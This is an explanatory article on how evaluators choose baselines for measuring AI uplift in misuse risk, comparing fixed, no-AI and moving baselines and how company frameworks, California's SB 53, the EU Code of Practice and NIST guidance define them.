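# Choosing a Baseline for Measuring How Much an AI Model Adds to Risk

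## What does it mean to measure AI uplift against a baseline?

AI uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than without it. AI companies, governments and researchers measure it to find out whether a new model would make serious misuse easier, and much of the evidence so far comes from biology. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the baseline, which is the resources, people, time and money that an evaluator assumes are available without the model. The same model can look important or nearly irrelevant depending on that choice.

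In a hypothetical test, 100 people who have each taken one college biology course get a day to write a correct plan for an ordinary laboratory procedure. With help from a new AI model, 40 succeed. If a comparable group of 100, restricted to what was online in 2021, produces 10 correct plans, the model seems to have added 30 successes. If the comparison group can instead use anything available today, including other companies' chatbots, and 35 succeed, then the same model with the same users has added 5.

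Experimenters use the term "counterfactual" for the "without" condition, meaning what would have happened if the person had not had the model. One person can't do a task for the first time both with and without the model, so a trial randomly assigns some people to work with it and others, the control group, to work without it. An exercise without a control group can't produce an uplift figure. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism of a 2023 classroom study in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots about biological threats. The study did not compare the chatbots' answers with what the students could have found on the internet.

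The term "uplift" is a little misleading, since a trial can also find no improvement, or a loss. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers the neutral "treatment effect" for that reason. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who have experience running such trials, also calls the term a misnomer but keeps it. It makes a more useful distinction between the control condition, which is the comparison group inside one study, and the baseline, which is the reference point for comparing uplift across studies or over time. The two can differ, as when a company promises to compare its model with the resources of a past year but gives its control group access to today's internet.

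Marginal risk is broader than uplift. It is the risk that releasing a model adds to what already exists. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* contrasts it with absolute risk, the total, which is generally harder to measure. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It defined marginal risk as the increase in risk from misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search, which are two quite different baselines.

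### Difference and ratio

Evaluators express uplift as either the success rate with the model minus the rate without it, or the first rate divided by the second. Against 2021 resources, the model raises the success rate of the novices above by 30 percentage points, or by a factor of 4.

Difference and ratio can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model A raises the success rate on a hard task from 1% to 5%, and model B raises it on an easier task from 40% to 60%. Model A has the larger ratio (5 against 1.5), but model B has the larger difference (20 percentage points against 4). This can happen only when the baselines differ. If both models were compared with the same control group on the same task, the two measures would rank them in the same order, because subtracting the same number from two results, or dividing both by it, doesn't change which is larger.

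Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, favor the ratio. It has no units, so it allows comparisons between tasks scored in different ways, and non-specialists can easily understand "five times better". When people cannot do the task at all without the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. This seems right for people who truly could not do the task before. But in a trial, zero successes among thirty people without the model does not establish that their true success rate is zero, and a single lucky success would make the ratio finite.

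*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues instead that increases in risk should be expressed in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) also measure uplift in absolute terms in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; the study is largely the work of Amazon researchers.) They consider uplift material when the model raises some score by at least 10% of that score's range, which is 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the rise is statistically significant. Both conditions must hold for people who write a plan with the model from scratch and for people who revise an existing plan with it.

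The two approaches give opposite results for models A and B. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be able to detect. Model A has a ratio of exactly 5, and B falls well short. If the success rate were one of Gupta and colleagues' scores, B would pass the 10-point threshold and A would not. Publishing the two success rates themselves avoids the problem because readers can then compute either measure.

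Each measure's maximum also falls as the baseline rises. If 80% of people succeed without the model, the model can add at most 20 percentage points, and the ratio can be at most 1.25.

### What a baseline has to state

A full baseline states its date, the tools it permits, whether those tools include other AI models, the person's skill, and the time and money available. Published evaluations often leave some of this out. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that readers of a company's model report often cannot tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did an intensive planning exercise.

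The date matters because "online resources" meant something different in 2021 than it does now. The permitted tools matter because the baseline always includes some technology. Another interviewee gave the example of coding assistant trials. Programmers already had software that completed their lines of code before these assistants existed, so the uplift was always relative to existing tools. Paskov and colleagues report that some control groups get basic internet search, while others can consult human experts or use alternative software.

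If the baseline includes other AI models, evaluators have to state which ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that "current AI systems" might cover the developer's own earlier models or only those of its competitors. On the first reading, a company that releases a slightly better model every few months would compare each model with the one before it.

Skill includes both knowledge of the subject and skill with AI. Gupta and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum for subject knowledge. Their biology participants had completed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field, or had equivalent experience. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who has never used a chatbot may gain little from one today and a good deal after six months of practice. Time and money determine how far a person can get by persistence alone.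 A novice with a year and a budget can read, take courses and keep trying after failures, which leaves less for the model to add.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a one-sentence template that covers most of this: in a given population and task, access to a given AI system caused a change of a certain size in a certain outcome, compared with a stated counterfactual, over a stated period. A claim that does not fit the template usually goes beyond its evidence.

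### Three baselines and how they are related

Assessments of AI risk use three main kinds of baseline. A fixed baseline is the set of resources available in a named past year, such as 2021 or 2023. A no-AI baseline is today's resources without AI models. A moving baseline is whatever people can get on the day of the assessment, including other AI models. The table extends the invented example to all three.

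| Baseline | What people may use without the model | Success without it | Success with it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Resources of 2021 | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| No-AI | Today's resources, minus AI models | 15% | 40% | 25 points |
| Moving | Today's resources, with other AI models | 35% | 40% | 5 points |

Researchers often use only two categories of baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, without modern AI systems, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. It gives 2023-level technology as an example of a pre-AI baseline, which combines the fixed baseline with the no-AI baseline. Papers, search engines and ordinary software keep improving with or without chatbots, so a no-AI baseline changes over time, unlike a fixed one. A fixed baseline may also include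 AI. According to Peppin and colleagues, the students in the 2023 classroom study were already using GPT-4 and Bard, chatbot models from OpenAI and Google.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes a moving baseline, judging open-weight releases against existing tools and proprietary models. It regards the added risk as minimal if a release only repeats what is cheap and accessible elsewhere. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sees some value in comparing a new model with other models but objects to making that the only comparison.

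A simple identity joins the fixed baseline to the moving one:

*uplift over a past year = uplift over today's resources + the change in those resources since that year*

In the example, the success rate with the model is 40% in both comparisons. Subtracting the 2021 baseline of 10% gives an uplift of 30 points, while subtracting the current baseline of 35% gives 5 points. The 25-point difference is how much the success rate of people without the new model has risen since 2021.

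The no-AI baseline separates that change into a non-AI part and an AI part. Going from 2021 resources to today's resources without AI raises the success rate from 10% to 15%, so the non-AI part is 5 points. Adding the other AI models raises it from 15% to 35%, so the AI part is 20 points. The full sum is 30 = 5 + 20 + 5.

Two evaluators can agree on every fact and still report different uplift, one 30 points and the other 5, because they chose different baselines. The 30 points include 25 that people could have had without the new model. The evaluator who reports 5 leaves those 25 out, although they are a real increase in what novices can do. If such gains are left out release after release, the result can be risk creep, in which total risk grows through many additions that are each too small to cross a threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of this and calls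 it the boiling frog.

The identity is only arithmetic, but it holds only if the task, scoring, people, time and money stay the same throughout, and if the group with the model also has today's other resources. These conditions are easy to break. For example, giving people a 2026 model but limiting their other resources to a 2021 archive would not measure the left-hand side of the equation. With ratios, the terms multiply instead of adding: 40/10 = 40/35 × 35/10, or roughly 4 = 1.14 × 3.5.

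The split into AI and non-AI parts is less reliable than the identity. If AI models helped write the tutorials and software on today's ordinary web, some of what looks like non-AI progress came from AI. If the year used for the fixed baseline already had chatbots, as 2023 did, the fixed baseline includes them but the no-AI baseline doesn't, so the non-AI part comes out too small and could even be negative.

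### From uplift to thresholds, and why uplift is not a probability of harm

Uplift figures matter because of frontier AI frameworks, the policies in which developers publish how they will handle severe risks. These frameworks set thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes as points at which a company may pause deployment or further development until it has sufficient protections. Most biology thresholds are capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring and security against theft.

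Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) finds much the same question in all the member companies' frameworks: whether the model can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. Those other resources are the baseline, and company policies set its year at 2021 or 2023, or don't specify one. "Significantly" is also open to interpretation, and the brief acknowledges that developers have to use their own judgment about it.

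Crossing such a threshold does not show how likely harm is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes risk in the traditional sense as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. Success at one task is a small part of that likelihood. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points out that a capability is neutral in itself and becomes risky only through someone's intentions and actions. Peppin and colleagues note that access to information is usually an early stage in a chain that also requires materials, laboratory facilities and practical skill.

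Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the novices' task is the first step in such a chain, and that a person who completes it gets through all the remaining steps one time in fifty. If the model raises success at the first step from 10% to 40% and does nothing for the rest, the chance of completing the whole chain rises from 0.2% to 0.8%. The difference shrinks from 30 percentage points to 0.6, but the ratio is still 4, which is an advantage of using the ratio. Neither figure measures how many people would try, or whether the model would lead more people to try.

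Estimating risk from uplift requires a separate model of the whole scenario. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first uses historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgment to estimate each parameter of a scenario without language models, then estimates what the models add. The inputs can be uncertain too. The experts in the study by Gupta and colleagues rated how likely written plans were to succeed, but those ratings remain projections because no one could ethically carry out the plans. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly recommends using its consensus threshold mainly to decide whether a model needs further risk assessment or further safeguards.

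## Which baselines do AI companies and laws use?

AI companies and lawmakers use different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft compares its models with whatever people can get now, including open-weight models from other companies. California's legislators chose public sources other than general-purpose AI models as their baseline. Anthropic has changed its baseline several times since 2023.

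Companies state these baselines in their frontier AI frameworks, usually in a phrase or a footnote to a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's own thresholds, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how it meets its legal obligations. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in July 2026. The table also covers the 2025 frameworks of Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft; California's frontier AI law, SB 53; the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice; and AI 800-1, draft guidance on misuse from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

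| Who | Document and date | What the model is compared with | Do other AI models count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, April 2025 (novices, known threats) | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Only those of 2021 |
| OpenAI | *Frontier Governance Framework*, 2026, Tier 1 | Publicly available information or search engines | Unclear |
| OpenAI | The same, Tier 2 | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Only those of 2021 |
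| Anthropic | *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, July 2026 (non-novel weapons) | Nothing stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic | The same (novel weapons) | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Yes, up to 2023 |
| Amazon | *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, February 2025 | Other publicly available research or tools | Unclear, but they fit the wording |
| Google DeepMind | *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3, September 2025 | Nothing stated in the threshold | Not stated |
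| Meta | *Frontier AI Framework*, February 2025 | Existing tools and resources | Unclear |
| Microsoft | *Frontier Governance Framework*, February 2025 | Currently available tools and information | Yes, open-weight models |
| California | SB 53, September 2025 | Information public in a similar form | No |
| European Union | Code of Practice, July 2025 | A reference model with acceptable risk | Yes, as the reference |
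| NIST | AI 800-1, second draft, January 2025 | What people could do without the model | They can, as existing tools |

### OpenAI and the tools of 2021

OpenAI has two thresholds for biology and chemistry, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance (relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021)" that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI requires tighter security for a model that reaches High, and safeguards against misuse before releasing it.

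ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the imagined novice has search engines, scientific papers and ordinary software but no modern chatbot. Read literally, the baseline also includes two AI systems that were available in 2021. OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, an early large language model, and DeepMind had released AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. Including GPT-3 probably makes little difference, because it was far weaker than the models OpenAI now assesses.

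"Unlimited access" covers the tools but not the person's time or money. OpenAI also gives no figure for "meaningful", so two evaluators who agree on the year could still disagree about whether an improvement is meaningful.

OpenAI's Critical threshold does not include the year. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can complete the entire process of making a threat without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. Only the first criterion needs a baseline, since the second concerns what the model does by itself. "Enable" implies that the expert could not have developed the threat without the model, but OpenAI doesn't specify what the expert would have had instead.

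OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks has a similar gap. It applies to a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", with no date for "existing". If a competitor's model has already removed a bottleneck, it's unclear whether the next model with the same ability also counts as removing it.

#### The "net new" test

Before it sets a threshold, OpenAI decides which kinds of risk to track closely. For a capability to qualify, its potential harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as partial inspiration for these five criteria.

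OpenAI counts an outcome as net new if people without access to frontier AI can't currently bring it about with existing tools and resources. The scale of the outcome, the kind of actor who causes it, and the cost to that actor all count as part of the outcome. So a harm that a wealthy state could already cause can still be net new if AI would let a few people with little money cause it.

OpenAI gives "available as of 2021" as an example of existing tools, which doesn't fit well with the word "currently". A task that was too expensive for a small group in 2021 might become affordable by 2026 because of a cheap new laboratory instrument with no AI in it. The outcome would then still be net new compared with what the tools of 2021 allowed, but not compared with what people can currently do without AI. The test therefore combines a fixed baseline with a no-AI baseline, and OpenAI does not explain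 which has priority when they lead to different results.

OpenAI uses the test to decide whether to track a type of risk at all, and the High threshold to decide whether a particular model needs stronger safeguards. A model that adds little to what other chatbots offer could still fall in a tracked category, because the test leaves frontier AI out of the comparison.

#### Two baselines in one scale

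OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* turns these thresholds into three tiers of CBRN risk. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical wording almost exactly, so Tier 2 keeps the 2021 baseline. Tier 1, which is new, covers models with "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", and models that provide minor uplift or lower barriers for experts.

Tier 1 doesn't specify a year, so it most naturally refers to the information available at the time of the assessment. Moving from Tier 1 to Tier 2 therefore changes the date of the comparison as well as the size of the advantage. It also changes the type of person considered, because Tier 1 mentions experts and Tier 2 is about novices.

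A model can therefore fit both tiers. In the earlier invented example, the new model's advantage is 5 percentage points if "publicly available information" includes what other companies' chatbots provide. An evaluator might well call that minimal, which would put the model in Tier 1. Compared with the tools of 2021, the advantage is 30 points, which looks like Tier 2.

OpenAI would presumably assign the higher tier, because it reports having treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. But a reader who knows only that a model offers little beyond public information can't infer that it is below Tier 2. One of OpenAI's examples for Tier 2 adds to the confusion. It is information that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet or in manuals, and OpenAI again doesn't specify the year.

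### Anthropic's changes since 2023

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic risks as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that "wouldn't have occurred without it". For misuse, it measured the increase in risk against what people could already get from sources such as search engines and textbooks. Anthropic didn't specify a year for these sources, so its baseline was closest to a no-AI baseline.

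Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), released that October as the first release of version 2, added a date to the baseline. It used 2023-level online resources as the comparison, for someone with funding and up to a year to spend. This was the most complete of the company baselines here because it covered the date, resources, money and time, and the threshold itself specified the person's skill. The main ambiguity was whether "online" resources included the chatbots of 2023.

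Anthropic removed the year in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026). That version had one threshold for weapons that already exist, which Anthropic calls non-novel, and another for novel ones. A model met the non-novel threshold if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The novel threshold covered significant help to more capable groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Neither threshold contained a baseline, and Anthropic left both unchanged in version 3.1 in April.

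Anthropic next revised the novel threshold in version 3.3, effective May 26, 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its changelog. The changelog lists no changes to that threshold in version 3.4, so the current wording almost certainly dates from May.

Under that wording, a model reaches the threshold if it can substitute for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons. A well-resourced team could then use the model to do work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic explains in a footnote that "otherwise" means, for example, "in a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023". In other footnotes, it says that these specialists number in the hundreds and that the team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programs.

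This baseline is two years later than OpenAI's and, unlike OpenAI's, explicitly includes AI. The team without the new model may use GPT-4, for instance, which came out in March 2023. Read literally, the footnote restricts only the AI models, so the team can use today's laboratory equipment, ordinary software and scientific literature alongside the AI of 2023. That is neither a fixed baseline nor a no-AI baseline. But Anthropic may have meant the world as it was in 2023, and the difference between the two readings will grow as other technology improves.

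Anthropic's current wording partly compares the model with a person. Evaluators used to decide whether a model's help was significant, but now they must decide whether the team would have needed a particular kind of specialist in 2023, and whether the model can do that specialist's job. This is easier to picture than "significantly help", but not obviously easier to test. Anthropic also lowered the scale of harm in the definition, from damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19 in version 3.0 to consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19 in the current version. Since the definition also describes a more demanding ability than before, it's hard to tell whether the threshold as a whole became easier or harder to reach.

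The non-novel threshold still has no baseline. In the invented example, "significantly help" could mean the gain over any of the three baselines. This may matter less for Anthropic's own models, because the company already has protections against this kind of misuse and plans to keep measures that are at least as robust. It therefore doesn't need a new uplift figure before each release to justify them. But Anthropic also recommends the threshold to the whole industry, and a developer that has not yet adopted such protections could choose the baseline that makes its model appear to help least.

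### Baselines for AI that speeds up AI research

Both companies also have thresholds for models that accelerate AI research. The baseline for these thresholds is a rate of progress or a level of productivity, and choosing a past year raises somewhat different problems.

OpenAI uses 2024 as its baseline for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline. The Critical threshold is reached if an AI agent is a superhuman research scientist, or if AI causes a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its o1 model to its o3 model. The step would take about four weeks at the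 faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

An advantage of using a past rate as the baseline is that the company can work it out from its records of when its 2024 models were ready. Finding the cause of a faster rate is harder, because a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying more computing power. OpenAI requires that the model be the cause, but doesn't explain how to separate the model's effect from the effects of everything else that has changed since 2024.

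Anthropic also began version 3 with a past rate, setting the threshold in version 3.0 at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In February 2025, Google DeepMind had similarly given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantial acceleration.

Anthropic used the 2018–2024 comparison for less than six weeks. In April 2026, version 3.1 replaced it with a test of whether progress is twice as fast as the company would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions" to research. It must also be plausible that automating research accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or general productivity. Models can also reach the threshold, without any comparison to a past rate, if they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

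On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes this as a clarification. Some readers had taken the old wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, while the company meant doubling the overall progress of AI capabilities. The two can be very different, because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

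But the edit also changed the baseline from a historical rate to an estimate of what would have happened without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Anthropic's descriptions of the edit are not quite consistent. On its updates page, it wrote that neither of its two clarifications significantly changed the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

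Version 3.4 brought back a historical comparison, but not with the years 2018 to 2024. Anthropic now requires progress at both twice the rate expected without AI and twice the fastest rate it has observed, over at least three generations of models, without significant AI contributions.

A hypothetical example shows why the extra condition matters. Suppose AI capabilities once improved by 10 points a year on some scale, with no significant help from AI. Later, progress becomes harder and would fall to 5 points a year, but AI research tools keep it at 10. Under version 3.1, this meets the rate condition because progress has doubled from 5 to 10. Under version 3.4 it doesn't, because progress would have to reach 20. Anthropic explains in the changelog that if gains from AI merely offset a slowdown elsewhere, the overall trend might continue unchanged. The company wants the threshold to capture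 the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, but concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic has reportedly now crossed this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a company filing of November 10, 2026, in which Anthropic says it met the threshold based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic had written the day before, in the system card for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner's article is a secondhand account in a newsletter that credits a bot as co-author, so it is weak support for such an important claim. The quoted reasoning does fit version 3.4, which allows Anthropic to act on a doubling it expects as well as one it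 observes.

A few days earlier METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had published an analysis based on internal data from Anthropic. METR found that the company was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is also a doubling, but its baseline is late 2025, when AI may already have been contributing a good deal to the research. If so, the speedup compared with using no AI could be more than twofold. It could also be less, if more staff and computing power account for part of the change. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in response that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

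### Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

Amazon's 2025 threshold applies to a model that gives non-experts expert-level, interactive instruction and provides "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" that would let them reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. The threshold doesn't tie the baseline to a year, so the baseline presumably moves as new research and tools become public. A competitor's chatbot is a publicly available tool in the ordinary sense, but Amazon doesn't state whether it counts. If it does, each new public chatbot makes it harder for Amazon's next model to reach the threshold. Amazon also didn't define "material" with a number. Gupta and colleagues later used a 10% mark, but they set it for their own study.

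Microsoft is the clearest of the four on this point. When it assesses a model's risk, it also considers the uplift the model provides over currently available tools and information, including open-weight models. It mentions closed models only to the extent that they count as "tools". The difference matters because a company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards to it, while people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it.

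Meta's "net new" criterion covered outcomes that people could not already achieve, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools and resources. For its most serious level of risk, Meta also required that a model would "uniquely enable" one of the threat scenarios in its framework. If two companies released equally capable models in the same week, neither model would uniquely enable a scenario, even if people could now do something they couldn't do a week earlier. Meta could avoid this result by comparing its model with a world without frontier AI, but the word "uniquely" alone doesn't require that.

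Google DeepMind's threshold for CBRN misuse concerns uplift to actors with low to medium resources that results in additional expected harm at a severe scale. "Uplift" and "additional" both imply a comparison, but the threshold doesn't specify a baseline for either. Because the threshold considers expected harm, an evaluator could find that two models raise success rates on a laboratory task by the same amount and still reach different conclusions about them.

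### What laws and public guidance compare models with

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. It excludes risks from information that a model outputs if the same information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data, such as those behind well-known chatbots.

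The exclusion works like a no-AI baseline. A developer can argue that the information was already available in a textbook or on a website, but not that it was available from a competitor's chatbot. Since there is no cutoff year, a paper published last week counts as already available.

However, the exclusion is about pieces of information, while uplift is about what people manage to do. A chatbot might give a user only facts from a library, but find them in seconds and arrange them into a plan for that user's situation. That plan may not exist anywhere else in a substantially similar form. The same goes for advice on why a particular attempt failed, which depends on details no textbook author could have known. So the exclusion is probably narrower than it first looks, although a developer could argue for a broader reading. It also does not cover a model's own actions, such as carrying out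 a cyberattack without human direction.

If someone publishes a chatbot's answer on an ordinary website, that website is a source other than a foundation model. A literal reading of "source" in the exclusion would therefore let a developer count the page, even though the text came from AI.

The European Union's Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, instead compares a new model with a reference model. A developer may treat its new model as "similarly safe or safer" if, among other things, the developer foresees no materially different ways for the new model to cause harm, finds that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and knows of no other difference that would increase the risk. The developer must also know enough about the reference model and have grounds to regard that model's own risk as acceptable. The developer then has lighter duties and can,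 for example, skip evaluation by independent outside experts.

This rule compares two models and does not measure uplift, so developers don't have to find out what a novice could do with a search engine. It is stricter than ordinary marginal risk in one respect, because a developer can't use a model with unacceptable risk as the reference, however many people already use that model.

Elsewhere, the Code contains an implicit human baseline. Its description of CBRN risk, which OpenAI repeats closely in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". "Lowering" implies a comparison with the barriers at another time or without certain tools, but the phrase doesn't specify a date or list of tools, so developers have to choose them.

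In the second draft of AI 800-1, its voluntary guidance, NIST advised developers in January 2025 to consider a model's marginal risk compared with existing tools, which can include other AI models. NIST did not set a baseline year, so a developer that follows the guidance can defend either a moving baseline or a comparison with older technology, provided that it explains the choice.

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both California's SB 53 and the European Code, but its fixed 2021 baseline comes from its own policy. That baseline is generally the more demanding choice. Neither the law nor the Code mentions 2021, so another developer could comply with both using a different baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves the SB 53 definition to other compliance documents.

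## Why tie the baseline to a past year?

The main argument for a fixed baseline is that a moving one can hide growing risk. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum called this a "shifting goalpost". It warned that as general resources improve, the apparent effect of new models might stay constant or even shrink, which could mask dangerous increases in what the models can do in absolute terms. It added that such increases might call for a response from society. But the Forum also noted that the wider risk changes over time, so a fixed year may be too inflexible to last, and it left the choice of baseline as an open question.

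### How small gains add up

In an invented example, 5% of novices can complete a task with the tools of 2021. Five successive AI models raise this to 8%, 11%, 14%, 17% and 20%. The developer's policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that adds at least 10 percentage points.

| Model | Success with it | Gain over the previous model | Ratio to the previous model | Gain over 2021 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
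| First | 8% | 3 points (over 2021 tools) | 1.60 (to 2021 tools) | 3 points |
| Second | 11% | 3 points | 1.38 | 6 points |
| Third | 14% | 3 points | 1.27 | 9 points |
| Fourth | 17% | 3 points | 1.21 | 12 points |
| Fifth | 20% | 3 points | 1.18 | 15 points |

None of the models crosses the threshold if the developer compares each one with the model before it, but the fourth does if the developer compares them all with the tools of 2021. By the fifth model, novices succeed four times as often as they did in 2021, and the policy with the moving baseline still hasn't required the developer to do anything.

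The table also shows both parts of the Forum's warning. The gain over the previous model stays at 3 points, but as a ratio it shrinks from 1.60 to 1.18, so a developer that prefers ratios would report that each new model matters less than the last.

This is risk creep, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) identifies as a danger of assessing only marginal risk. It can happen without anyone being careless or dishonest, as in the example, where all five assessments are accurate.

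A lower threshold would not solve the problem. At 2 points, all five models would cross it, including the first, even though novices using that model still fail 92% of the time. And a developer that released twice as many models, each improving half as much over the last, would again stay below the threshold.

If the developer had skipped the first four models and released only the fifth, that model would have added 15 points at once and easily crossed the threshold, even though the public would have ended up with the same model. So when the baseline is the previous release, the result depends partly on the release schedule. This is a realistic concern, since OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it could develop and deploy better models more often than ever.

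Small steps are also hard to detect in a trial. With the usual statistical settings (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), a trial needs about 2,300 people in each group to distinguish a 17% success rate from a 14% one, and about 100 to distinguish 17% from 5%. An uplift trial with thousands of participants would be very expensive. A developer that compares the fourth model with the third in a trial of ordinary size would probably find no significant difference, and a reader could easily mistake that for evidence that nothing had changed.

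### When a developer's own releases raise the baseline

The example also works with only one developer. If a policy compares a new model with whatever is publicly available, the developer's previous model becomes part of the baseline as soon as the public can use it, unless the policy excludes it. The Frontier Model Forum interprets Meta's "existing tools and resources" as including other frontier models. On a plain reading, that covers Meta's own earlier models as well as its rivals'.

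There is a reasonable argument for counting earlier releases in the baseline. After the third release, 14% of novices can do the task. If the developer then puts perfect safeguards on the fourth model alone, novices can go back to the third, and 14% will still succeed. The safeguards would prevent only 3 percentage points of the 12-point increase that triggered them.

But a developer that runs its models on its own servers can also add safeguards to the third model or withdraw it. It therefore makes more sense for the developer to re-examine the whole series after seeing the fourth model's result than to treat the first three models as fixed. The argument for counting earlier releases in the baseline is stronger if they were open-weight, and stronger still for models from other companies, which the developer never controlled.

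Modified versions of a model can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI does not ordinarily require additional safety measures for a model that it fine-tunes, compresses or otherwise derives from one below its High threshold, unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. In the example, the third model is 9 points above the tools of 2021. A 3-point gain from fine-tuning might not look significant, but it would put the new version 12 points above those tools and over the line. OpenAI's framework partly protects against this because it also covers any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. That protection works only if whoever makes the decision knows how close the original model was to the threshold.

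### Comparable results and firmer commitments

A fixed baseline also makes results from different years comparable, as long as the task, the scoring and the kind of participant stay the same. The Frontier Model Forum credits static standards with "consistency and clear benchmarks". In the example, gains of 3, 6 and 9 points over 2021 form a trend, so a reader can guess that the next model will cross the 10-point threshold. A reader who saw only gains of 3, 3 and 3 over the previous model couldn't tell that the threshold was close. Seeing the trend early is useful because safeguards take time to build. OpenAI, for instance, plans to start work on them when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before formally determining that it does.

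A date also makes a commitment harder to reinterpret. Just before a launch, a company has a lot to lose from finding that its model needs stronger safeguards. If the baseline is "currently available tools", employees can argue, and may well believe, that a rival's new chatbot or a newly published manual belongs in the comparison and that the model therefore adds little risk. They can't make that argument with a baseline of 2021, because neither the chatbot nor the manual existed then.

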